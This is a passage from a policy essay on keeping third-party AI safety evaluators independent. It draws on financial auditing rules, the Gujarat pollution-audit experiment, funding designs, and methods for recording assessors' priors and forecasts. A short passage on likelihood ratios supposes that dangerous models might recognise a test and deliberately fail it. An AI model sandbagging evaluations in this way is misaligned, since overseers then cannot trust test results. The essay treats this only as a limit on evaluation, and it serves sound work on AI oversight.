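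Timing would matter more than in medicine. A legal duty on OpenAI to report that it had paid for FrontierMath could have overridden the contract that kept Epoch AI silent. But if the reports were yearly, the payment might still have come to light months after people had formed their opinion of o3's score. Companies would need to report paying for a test by the time they publish their results on it.

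Charitable funders could report their grants to evaluators along with any stakes that they or their main donors hold in AI companies. This would fill the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1's questions about shares. Investors could report their holdings in evaluators and whether those holdings come with a board seat or voting rights. This would show what influence Anthropic has over Goodfire.

Donations from AI companies' employees are harder to trace because the employees give their own money. Anthropic's accounts, for example, would not show its employees' gifts to Transluce. The donors, or a charitable fund that passes on their gifts, would have to file the matching report. To avoid exposing individuals' finances, whoever files it could give the names to a regulator, which would publish the totals. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, recommends involving outside third parties in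 disclosure, and a regulator could be one.

Some ties would not appear in any payer's records. *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting* compared orthopaedic surgeons' declarations with Open Payments, but had to leave out employment, unpaid consulting and seats on professional societies' boards because the database had no matching categories. In AI, friendships, unpaid advice and the hope of being invited back would be missing for the same reason.

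Job talks also fall partly outside a payer's records. A company could report whom it has interviewed, even though no money changes hands, but it can't know that an evaluator plans to apply next month. Voluntary declarations sometimes work, as when METR disclosed its evaluator's talks with Anthropic. But about half of the surgeons with significant payments declared nothing, even though anyone could look those payments up, and ties that nobody can look up are even easier to leave out.

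## Auditing: disclosure, bans and who pays the auditor

Public companies hire accounting firms to check their accounts for investors. Investors want a strict auditor, but the company chooses and pays the firm, so an auditor who objects too often may lose the contract to a more lenient rival. Auditors can't avoid this conflict of interest without giving up the job, whereas doctors can avoid some of theirs by turning down lunches and consultancies.

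Outside evaluators of AI are in a similar position, even if they charge nothing, because the company usually decides who gets access. US accounting is a useful comparison because regulators first tried disclosure, which left investors to judge auditors' ties to their clients, and Congress then banned many of those ties.

### From published fees to banned services

From early 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, made companies publish what they paid their auditors for the audit and for other work. The energy company Enron disclosed that it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, slightly more for other work than for the audit. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal by the end of that year. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen looked the other way rather than risk upsetting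 a valuable client. Investors could see the fees but couldn't learn from them what Andersen had overlooked.

In July 2002 the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, which banned accounting firms from selling many other services to companies they audit. The banned services include bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets, running internal audits and giving investment advice. An auditor that kept a client's books would be checking its own work, and one that sold expensive advice would have more to lose by annoying the client. Auditors may still do other work, such as tax services, if the client's audit committee, a group of its directors, approves it in advance. The committee, rather than the company's managers, is also responsible for hiring the auditor.

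The SEC set out the detailed rules in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003). Some of these rules leave it to other people to judge a conflict of interest, while others remove the conflict.

| Rule | Type | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish what they pay the auditor for audits and other services | Disclosure | Investors |
| Auditors tell the audit committee which accounting treatments they discussed with managers, and which they prefer | Disclosure inside the company | Audit committee |
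| Auditors may not sell clients the listed services | Prohibition | Auditor |
| Partners must leave a client's audit after five or seven years, depending on their role | Prohibition | Auditor |
| A firm may not audit a company if certain of its managers worked on the audit for that firm in the past year | Prohibition | Auditor |
| Audit partners may not earn pay for selling a client other services | Prohibition | Auditor |

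The rule on accounting treatments deserves more attention from AI companies than it gets. It requires the auditor to disclose a disagreement about the evidence, which is easier to act on than a financial tie. An AI evaluator could tell the company's board which readings of an ambiguous result it had discussed with staff, and which it preferred. The directors would then learn of differences like the one between METR and Anthropic, where the evaluator favoured "roughly 2" and managers had written "less than 2".

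Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register accounting firms, set standards, inspect their work and punish misconduct. It designed the board to resist pressure from the profession. Only two of the five members may be or have been certified accountants, and none may take money from an accounting firm except a fixed pension. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory levy in proportion to their market value, so they can't withdraw their money after a harsh inspection. The money from fines goes to scholarships for accounting students, so the board doesn't gain from imposing fines.

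Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This would answer Desai's question about who would audit AI companies' auditors.

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the company still pays its auditor, and although partners must rotate, the firm can keep the client indefinitely. A new partner may look at the accounts afresh but has the same commercial reason to keep the client happy. Three former SEC chairmen argued for requiring companies to change audit firms, but Congress only ordered a study of the idea.

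### What published fees and partners' names can achieve

Researchers cannot easily tell from published fees whether an auditor's other work for a client damages the audit. Companies that buy a lot of advice from their auditor may be unusually complicated or in trouble, and either could make their accounts worse. The advice could also improve the audit by teaching the auditor more about the business. So neither a link between high fees and bad accounts nor the absence of one would prove whether the fees corrupted the auditor. Koivula and Tlaie write that research on auditing shows financial dependence and similar incentives "systematically bias findings" in managers' favour. Comparing companies that chose how much advice to buy could not establish a claim that strong.

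Credit ratings offer somewhat better comparisons, because two sets of raters sometimes judge the same thing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two examples. In one, a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than colleagues who dealt with the business side. In the other, ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither example shows the effect of disclosing payments, but both suggest that the source of a rater's income affects its ratings.

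Another approach is to make the person in charge of the audit publicly answerable for it. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved the results of financial audits, and suggest that AI auditors might sign theirs too. Signing makes people more careful by attaching their reputation to the work, though it doesn't reveal conflicts of interest. It could also stop a lead auditor from acting as a front for a subcontractor with ties to the company.

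Research from one country may not apply to another, because countries name auditors in different ways. In Britain, lead partners have had to sign audit reports in their own name since 2008. In America, the firm signs in its own name, and since 2017 it has identified the partner in a separate form filed with the PCAOB, which investors have to look up. American auditors also already faced a high risk of lawsuits from investors, so naming the partner may have had less effect there.

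The timing could matter too, because Britain introduced signatures during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. In a simple comparison of audits before and after the rule, the effect of that caution could look like an effect of signatures. If British studies find an improvement and American ones don't, neither group of researchers has necessarily made a mistake.

For AI, the British version, in which the lead auditor signs the report, is the better one to copy. Having the lead assessor sign the conclusion of a safety case costs almost nothing. However, a signature would help less with catastrophic risk than with accounts, because an assessor's reputation suffers only if someone eventually finds the error, and that is less likely with catastrophic risk.

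### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Auditors visited each factory three times a year to measure pollution in its wastewater and chimneys, and sent their reports to the factory and the regulator.

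The old system already had some of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for false reports. But the factory still hired and paid the firm, and everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost up to about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

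The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- Auditors got a flat 45,000 rupees per factory from a central pool of money raised for the study.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, re-checked a random 20% of readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
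- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system so that the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was probably there.

| | Old system | New system |
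|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles, but 59% of the re-checks were over it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

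Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems at once in 2010. They were about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard at a factory they were assigned to than at one that had hired them. Since these were the same firms, the change did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This should worry anyone who relies on an evaluator's good character, or on a declaration that describes the evaluator but not the terms of the job.

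About six months after the last audit, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution fell, but air pollution did not change significantly. Part of the gap comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

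Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This was probably because of how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a factory exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% when a factory exceeded it by less than half. Accurate reports changed what factories did when they were likely to lead to penalties. An honest evaluation of an AI model may achieve much less if nobody has the power to delay the model's release.

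### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together because they had too few factories to test them separately, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They also argue that paying auditors from a pool would do little if factories could still choose a lenient one, and that re-checks would do little if a reputation for leniency still brought auditors work.

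The pay for accuracy began a year later, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the assigned factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, relative to the other factories and to earlier trends. That suggests the bonus mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests the re-checks also had their own effect. When the colleges began re-checking factories under the old system, auditors who had recently been re-checked reported more accurately at other factories under that system.

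Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the change. Auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per factory than under the old system, but the researchers estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees in costs. An auditor who cared only about money would have kept the extra pay and continued to invent readings, unless someone was likely to notice.

The reforms cost roughly $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, though the researchers call these figures far from definitive. They followed the factories for only about two years, and warn that auditors and re-checkers could collude over a longer period. Nicholas Ryan, one of the researchers, told Quartz that the regulator was adopting assigned auditors, standard pay and random checks (*India cut pollution by not letting the polluters pay to be audited*). He thought the advice was probably less relevant to US environmental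 regulators, because automated equipment often measures emissions there.

The Gujarat result is the strongest evidence for changing an assessor's incentives instead of declaring them, but it is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat's auditors often made up numbers, which people do knowingly and can stop doing when it no longer pays. An AI evaluator with a conflict of interest may sincerely read an ambiguous result too generously. In the valuation experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents remained badly biased even when offered a small bonus for accuracy.

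Pollution is also easy to measure again. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests for dangerous capabilities, which would discourage careless or selective testing. But nobody can re-measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe next year, and paying evaluators for agreeing with a second opinion on that might only teach them to guess what the second evaluator will think.

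The study also shows how little some disclosures convey. According to a note on the cover of the working-paper version by Duflo and colleagues, one or more of the researchers had declared a financial tie that might matter to the study. The note doesn't identify the researchers or the tie, and refers readers to a website for details.

### Shares, friendships and new jobs

Brundage and colleagues propose that nobody who directly owns shares in an AI company should lead an audit of it. Others on the audit team could own shares if they disclosed them. Selling the shares removes the financial tie, so readers no longer have to guess how it affected the audit. Former Anthropic staff can sell their shares more easily now that the company is listed, but OpenAI's shares remain harder to sell.

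Many people hold shares indirectly through pension or index funds, and few would know how much of a listed AI company they own. A rule that excluded index fund holders would exclude almost everyone with savings. Brundage and colleagues leave the exact limits for later and suggest adapting existing rules on auditors' investments.

Recusal suits ties that, unlike shares, can't be sold. An evaluator with a close friend on the team that built a model could work on a different company, and someone in job talks could hand over the assessment until the talks ended. A large accounting firm can do this easily. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people on its October assessment of Anthropic, so losing one person could have removed much of the team's expertise. Recusal would still have been worth considering for the person who had been in talks with Anthropic, at least for the parts of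 the work that relied most on judgment.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between an auditor and its client. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, because an evaluator may be lenient towards a former or future employer. The American rule for accountants bars an audit firm from auditing a client if one of the client's senior finance executives worked on the audit too recently. If AI regulators copied this rule, a company could get rid of a tough evaluator for a year by hiring one of the evaluator's staff as head of safety. With so few evaluators, it would be better to make the person wait and let the organisation continue evaluating the company.

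### The shortage of people without ties

The most serious objection to all these rules is that few people understand frontier AI well enough to assess it, and many of those who do have worked for an AI company or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialist organisations probably employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Even some people who campaign for independent audits have ties to AI companies. The Decoder reports that AVERI, the nonprofit Brundage founded after seven years at OpenAI, raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies.

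A tie to one company doesn't have to disqualify someone from assessing the others. Suppose 300 people are qualified, and 180 of them have a tie to exactly one of four companies, 45 to each. A rule covering only ties to the company under assessment would exclude 45 people and leave 255. A rule that also covered ties to its competitors would leave only 120. The stricter rule has a purpose, since a rival's shareholder might gain from a harsh finding, but it leaves fewer than half as many assessors. A reasonable rule would ban ties to the assessed company and require disclosure of ties to rivals.

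The rules can also depend on a person's role in the audit. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a company could work on a narrow technical part of its audit while someone else led the audit. For example, a former OpenAI engineer could explain how a monitoring system works without deciding whether it is good enough. This lets the audit use the engineer's expertise while limiting their influence, though the leader may still rely heavily on what the engineer says.

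### A revenue cap with four clients

An audit firm can also become financially dependent on a client even if none of its staff own the client's shares. Brundage and colleagues say audit firms should avoid relying on any one client for a material part of their revenue. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that either figure suits frontier AI, because there are so few potential clients.

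If an evaluator needs $10 million a year and has only four possible clients, who supply all of it in equal parts, each provides 25% of its income, which is well above the usual limits. The evaluator must find other funding to comply.

| Limit per client | Most it can earn from four clients | Amount it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4 million | $6 million |
| 15% | $6 million | $4 million |
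| 25% | $10 million | Nothing |

A cap meant to protect the evaluator can also make losing a client more expensive, which gives the evaluator another reason not to upset anyone. Suppose it earns $1.5 million from each of four clients and $4 million elsewhere, exactly meeting the 15% limit. If one client leaves after a critical report, total income falls to $8.5 million and each remaining client provides almost 18% of it, which is over the limit. Unless the evaluator finds more outside money, it has to cut its income from each of the other three to about $1.09 million. Its total income then falls to about $7.3 million, so losing a $1.5 million client has cost it $2.7 million.

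Regulators could avoid this by averaging income over several years or by suspending the limit when a client leaves. They could also let evaluators count fees for assessing smaller AI companies or for other work, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Grants would help too, though some of the richest donors made their money from AI. But a revenue cap would not make evaluators less dependent on AI companies for access. METR would satisfy any cap because it takes no fees from the companies it studies, but it still relies on them to grant access.

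### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

A flat fee still leaves evaluators worried about future work and access, so Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to payment by the assessed company. The money could come from insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry-wide levy. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they might care little about a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model because there is so little evidence, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, AI companies still choose most of their outside evaluators.

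In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed more specifically that AI companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. They estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, close to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would switch to evaluating another company after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

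With a fund like this, an evaluator's next contract would no longer depend on one company's opinion of it. The Gujarat experiment supports that part of the idea, but its pool held money raised for research, not contributions from the factories. If AI companies can stop paying, the fund's managers may become anxious to please them all, so the PCAOB's compulsory levy is a better model. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money. This would save time but could give the companies influence over the founding rules.

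The proposal closest to the Gujarat system is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (28 September 2026). It calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, act as a neutral intermediary by assigning them to companies, and use industry fees to help pay for audits. The government would oversee the audit firms directly. The memo's main recommendations don't include re-checks or accuracy-based pay for auditors, though the clearinghouse could add both.

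Its biggest weakness is that the fees are "opt-in". Gujarat's factories had to accept the auditor they were given, but an AI company that feared a bad report could stay out. The companies that joined might then be the ones with the least to hide, or those that most wanted official approval. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. Compulsory audits would stop companies from opting out, and Johnson's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want them.

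A working auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect firms that do the job properly from rivals who undercut them. In Gujarat, a proper audit cost more to carry out than the usual fee covered. A clearinghouse that set the fee and assigned the work would remove the advantage of doing poor audits.

Assigning evaluators would be harder in AI than in Gujarat because AI evaluators specialise. Apollo Research focuses on deception and SecureBio on biology, so a given task may have only two or three suitable candidates. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where learning about a client is expensive, such as financial auditing. Longer assignments make sense for embedded evaluators too, but would give them more time to make friends with the people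 they assess. A company could keep the same main evaluator for two or three years while an outsider re-checks part of the work.

A federal clearinghouse would also give the government power over who examines each company. The Federation worries in its own memo about growing partisan influence on federal agencies. An administration that favoured one AI company could send it a lenient evaluator and its rival a hostile one. Choosing evaluators at random from a published list of qualified candidates would make this much harder.

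Random choice would also let researchers compare what the same evaluators reported when they were assigned to companies and when companies hired them, as Duflo and colleagues did with audit firms. For this, some companies would have to keep hiring their own evaluators. With only a handful of AI companies, the comparison would take years to become informative, and it would work best for repeatable tests.

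## Ways to record a prior and whether recording it helps

A rule can at most require evaluators to write down what they believed before an assessment. Selling their shares doesn't change those beliefs, and neither does a clearinghouse that stops companies from choosing who assesses them. Evaluators could record their beliefs in at least four ways, which suit different readers.

| Format | What the assessor writes | When | Who can use it |
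|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | The chance that the claim is true, with reasons | Before seeing the evidence | Readers who want to substitute their own starting point |
| Sealed forecast | The test result the assessor expects | Before the test, to be opened afterwards | Anyone who scores the assessor's accuracy |
| Likelihood ratio | How strongly the result supports the claim | After the test, using error rates estimated beforehand | Readers who have a prior of their own |
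| Range of priors | The conclusion that follows from each of several priors | After the test | Decision-makers who disagree about the prior |

### A stated probability, with reasons

The simplest record is a sentence such as "I think there is a 30% chance that this model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen", followed by the reasons. Readers can then see which evidence the number already includes. Suppose the assessor would have said 15% before seeing the model do well on a public biology test. A reader who starts from 30% and raises it because of the same test counts that evidence twice and ends up at 51%.

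In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued nonbinding draft guidance on Bayesian drug trials, which combine their own data with a prior about how well the drug works. The prior often comes from earlier trials. The FDA's summary of the guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), advises companies to specify and justify the prior in the trial's protocol and to document how they constructed it. It also advises them to send the agency these details before the trial begins, so that there is time to discuss them, and to consider how reliable and relevant any outside data behind the prior are.

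AI risk assessors rarely have anything comparable to an earlier trial to build on, so their priors depend more on judgment. But before the test begins, they could still justify a prior to someone who can object to it, since an objection to the prior made after the results are in looks like an objection to the conclusion.

An assessor's record on other questions can also help readers decide how seriously to take a prior. Cooke's method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for technical risks such as nuclear accidents, mixes the questions of interest with calibration questions. The organisers know the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, experts give a low, a middle and a high figure. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 5% chance that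 it is above the high one.

Each expert then gets two scores. The calibration score is the probability that, if the expert's percentages were right, the mismatch would be at least as large as the one observed. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight in the combined answer is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration can get no weight. For example, on 20 calibration questions, the truth should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's range about twice. If it falls outside eight times, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because bad luck alone would cause that many misses only about once in 2,400 attempts.

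For AI, the calibration questions could ask how many tasks a recent model solved on an unpublished test. A company could then weight its assessors by accuracy instead of seniority. But someone who is good at predicting test scores may be bad at predicting what criminals will do with a model.

People often ask assessors to estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, but this is a poor substitute for a prior on the claim being tested. Suppose two assessors both put that chance at 20%. One fears engineered pandemics within a few years and thinks there is a 40% chance that the current model could help to start one. The other fears losing control of much later systems and puts the same claim at 2%. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, because they trust governments to prevent it, might also say 40%. People can't see these differences from the overall estimate. It would also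 barely change after one test of one model, so nobody could use it to check whether the assessor responded sensibly to the result.

### A sealed forecast of the result

An assessor can also predict the test result instead of the danger, for example that a model will probably solve six of 20 hacking tasks and almost certainly no more than 11. This prediction can be checked within days or weeks, even if the danger never materialises.

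The assessor can leave the forecast with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short code computed from the text. The code doesn't reveal the forecast, but anyone who later receives the text can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has changed it. The text should include some random characters, because otherwise a reader could try "1%", "2%" and so on until one produced the same code. Someone also has to make sure that each assessor records only one forecast per test, because an assessor who recorded ten could reveal only the one that looked best afterward.

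Social scientists already collect forecasts in this way. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, which opened in 2020, researchers describe a study and gather predictions before they release the results. The forecasts show which findings were surprising and how people respond to evidence. When psychologists saw results from a project that repeated earlier experiments, they adjusted their beliefs, but by less than Bayes' rule would justify. Personal investment in the findings did not undermine this adjustment, which is mildly encouraging for assessors who have a stake in the answer.

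A few studies of AI have also collected forecasts before measuring the results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected it to take years, but a test soon afterwards showed that one of OpenAI's models could already do it. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them faster. On average they took longer with the tools, but they still believed afterwards that the tools had sped them up.

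### A likelihood ratio that leaves the prior to the reader

Forensic scientists have good reason to keep priors out of their reports. A DNA examiner usually doesn't know the rest of the case, and deciding who is guilty is the court's job. Europe's network of forensic laboratories therefore recommends reporting a likelihood ratio. For a DNA match, this is how many times more probable the match is if the suspect left the DNA than if a stranger did.

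If one person in a million has the same DNA profile, the likelihood ratio is about a million. In a city of four million people, about four others would also match, so without other evidence the chance that the suspect left the DNA is only about 20%. If other evidence had already made it 10% likely that the suspect left the DNA, the match would make it almost certain. People who ignore the prior may mistake a one-in-a-million chance that a stranger would match for a one-in-a-million chance that the suspect is innocent.

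This division of labour would suit outside evaluators of AI, who know their tests well but don't decide whether to release a model. They could report, for example, that a clean result is a fifth as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. A board or regulator would then supply the prior, so nobody would have to ask the evaluators what they think about AI in general.

The ratio still depends on judgment. DNA examiners can use large databases to estimate how rare a profile is, but AI evaluators have no comparable collection of models known to be dangerous. Their ratios therefore partly reflect how likely they think models are to hide what they can do.

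Rare errors also limit how strong the evidence can be. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match in one in 10,000 comparisons, its likelihood ratio can't be much above 10,000, however rare the DNA profile is. Similarly, if 5% of dangerous models would recognise a test and deliberately fail it, a clean result can't reduce the odds of danger by more than a factor of 20, even if the evaluator repeats the test. An evaluator who claims a larger reduction should explain why they think deception is less likely than that.

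### The same evidence under several priors

Assessors can avoid choosing a prior by reporting what several priors would imply. The FDA advises drug companies to address how their prior affects the results and the design's "operating characteristics", which summarise how well a planned trial is likely to perform, such as how often it would lead to the right conclusion. Companies generally estimate these by simulation.

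Ordinary arithmetic is enough for a simple AI test. The test in the earlier example flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and the rule is to hold back any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous.

| Prior | Dangerous models the company would clear | Safe models the company would clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 90% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

The test affects the decision only in the middle row. A company whose assessors start at 1% would clear every model whatever the test showed, and could still publish an impressive account of the testing. A board should ask for a table like this before it pays for the test.

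Reporting results for a range of priors doesn't expose anyone's beliefs, but a wide enough range will support almost any decision. A company could also choose a favorable range, such as 0.1% to 1%. Someone else should therefore set the range, and the executives making the decision should still have to say which prior they relied on.

### Whether writing down a belief makes it harder to change

Asking assessors to state a prior could make their final judgment worse. In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) found that people who had to write down a first estimate before receiving more information ended up with substantially less accurate beliefs. They attribute this to an internal desire to be consistent.

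*Preferences for Consistency* (2011), an earlier working paper by the same economists, describes an experiment of this kind. They asked 54 people to estimate the number of peas in a bowl of 3,000 and paid them more for more accurate estimates. Twenty-eight of them wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter noted, and then learned that an earlier group's average estimate was 2,615. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing until they had heard the average.

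The average was useful, since only five of the 28 first estimates were closer to the truth. But many people who had already committed themselves to an estimate made little use of it. About 28% of them finished within 300 peas of the average, compared with 54% of the others, and their final estimates were on average 512 peas further from the truth than the others'. The groups were small and no one has expertise in estimating peas in a bowl, but the effect is large enough to take seriously.

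Another experiment in the working paper suggests why people stick to their first answer. Participants estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. Other participants then chose one of two estimators for a further task, knowing only how far apart each person's two estimates were. Three quarters chose the more consistent estimator. The estimators evidently expected this, because their two estimates differed by 17 on average when they were competing to be chosen and by 54 when they were not. Among those who were competing, consistency was no longer a reliable sign of accuracy.

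AI evaluators could face the same temptation. If companies and funders prefer experts who never seem to change their minds, evaluators who publish their priors would have a reason to keep their conclusions close to those priors.

*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) found the opposite effect. In one experiment, people predicted how well they would do on a difficult anagram task, either before or after they did it. Those who predicted beforehand changed their beliefs about their verbal ability more. Their predictions were further from their actual scores, so they had a larger gap to explain. In another experiment, people committed to an evaluation of new scientific studies before they knew the results. This eliminated the link between their initial beliefs and their evaluation of the evidence, and they updated their beliefs more.

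People in the pea experiment committed to an answer, which they could defend by ignoring what they learned next, while people in Ebersole's last experiment committed to a view of the evidence, which made it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result. This difference may not be the whole explanation, but it is another reason for assessors to record how reliable they think the test is along with their prior. If an assessor has written that a flag would be strong evidence of danger, they can't easily call the test unreliable after it flags the model.

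It may also help assessors to delay forming a view. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, found that people who suspended their own judgment made better use of other people's opinions. An experienced AI evaluator can hardly avoid having a prior, but members of a team could read one another's reasons before any of them settles on a number. However, their estimates would then no longer be independent, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence.

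### Who reads the record, and when

Having to justify a judgment can make people think about it more carefully, or it can just make them defend it. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when each happens. People are most likely to criticise their own thinking if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it. It also helps if they don't know what their audience thinks, and if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and sound reasoning. People who have already taken a position are more likely to defend it.

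In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people to write down their thoughts on four political issues, such as the death penalty. Some answered anonymously, and others expected to justify their views to another participant. Raters scored the complexity of each person's thoughts from 1 to 7, giving higher scores for considering several sides of an issue and how those sides relate.

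| What the person expected | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| To stay anonymous | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| To face a listener with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| To face a liberal listener | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| To face a conservative listener | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Taking a position simplified people's thinking if they expected to defend it, but not if they stayed anonymous. This suggests that an assessor's prior will do less harm if it stays confidential during the work. But Falk and Zimmermann's explanation is that people want to be consistent with themselves, and keeping a forecast secret does not remove that wish. The studies also measured different things, and complex thinking can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Sealing the prior until the assessor has submitted a posterior is probably worthwhile, but it may not solve the whole problem.

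It also matters who reads the prior first. People in the 1989 experiment who wrote their thoughts first expressed more liberal views to a liberal listener and more conservative views to a conservative one. An AI evaluator who sends a prior to the company being assessed knows which answer the company would like. A regulator or outside reviewer whose opinion the evaluator doesn't know would be a better first reader, and the evaluator should know about this reader before starting work.

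Assessors should also be able to revise their estimates. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people who have to answer for something they can't undo put most of their effort into justifying it, which makes them "more extreme and more rigid". The original entry has to stay so that it can be scored, but the form could have space underneath for dated revisions and the reasons for them. Assessors would then be expected to explain keeping an estimate as well as changing it.

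Judging assessors only on how well they reason has risks. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that focus on the benefits of this approach, and also notes blind spots. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, report the worry that it can become a bureaucratic ritual in which analysts put their effort into looking rigorous. A form for recording priors could easily become the same kind of ritual. Scoring the forecasts would give assessors a reason to be accurate as well as to complete the form.

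Nobody appears to have tested whether recording a prior helps or harms AI assessors. A company could do so with little extra work by asking a random half of its assessors to record a prior before each of many tests, then comparing the accuracy of the two groups' final judgments.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model, Model K, can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A full trial will take three months to prepare, so an outside evaluator first runs a one-week test of 20 smaller hacking tasks. The company will restrict the model for now if the chance that it has this ability is above 10%. The evaluator's record might look like this:

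| Entry | What the evaluator writes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | With safeguards off, Model K can break into at least one of ten named test networks within 48 hours. Another evaluator will run the trial by 31 March. | Before the test |
| Prior | 20%. The previous model broke into none of the ten but came close once. | Before the test |
| Expected result | A 22% chance of solving 12 or more tasks: 70% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. | Before the test |
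| What would change my mind | Fewer than 12 tasks would bring me down to about 8%, and I would no longer support restrictions. | Before the test |
| Result | Model K solved 13 tasks. | After the test |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7 | After the test |
| Posterior | 64% | After the test |
| Outcome | Model K broke into two of the ten networks. | After the full trial |
| Brier scores | 0.64 for the prior and 0.13 for the posterior | After the full trial |

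A 20% prior means odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 7 gives odds of 1.75, or a probability of 64%. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Here it happened, so the prior scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, and the posterior scores (0.64 − 1)², or 0.13. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The evaluator's forecast of the one-week test scores 0.61, because the evaluator gave what happened only a 22% chance.

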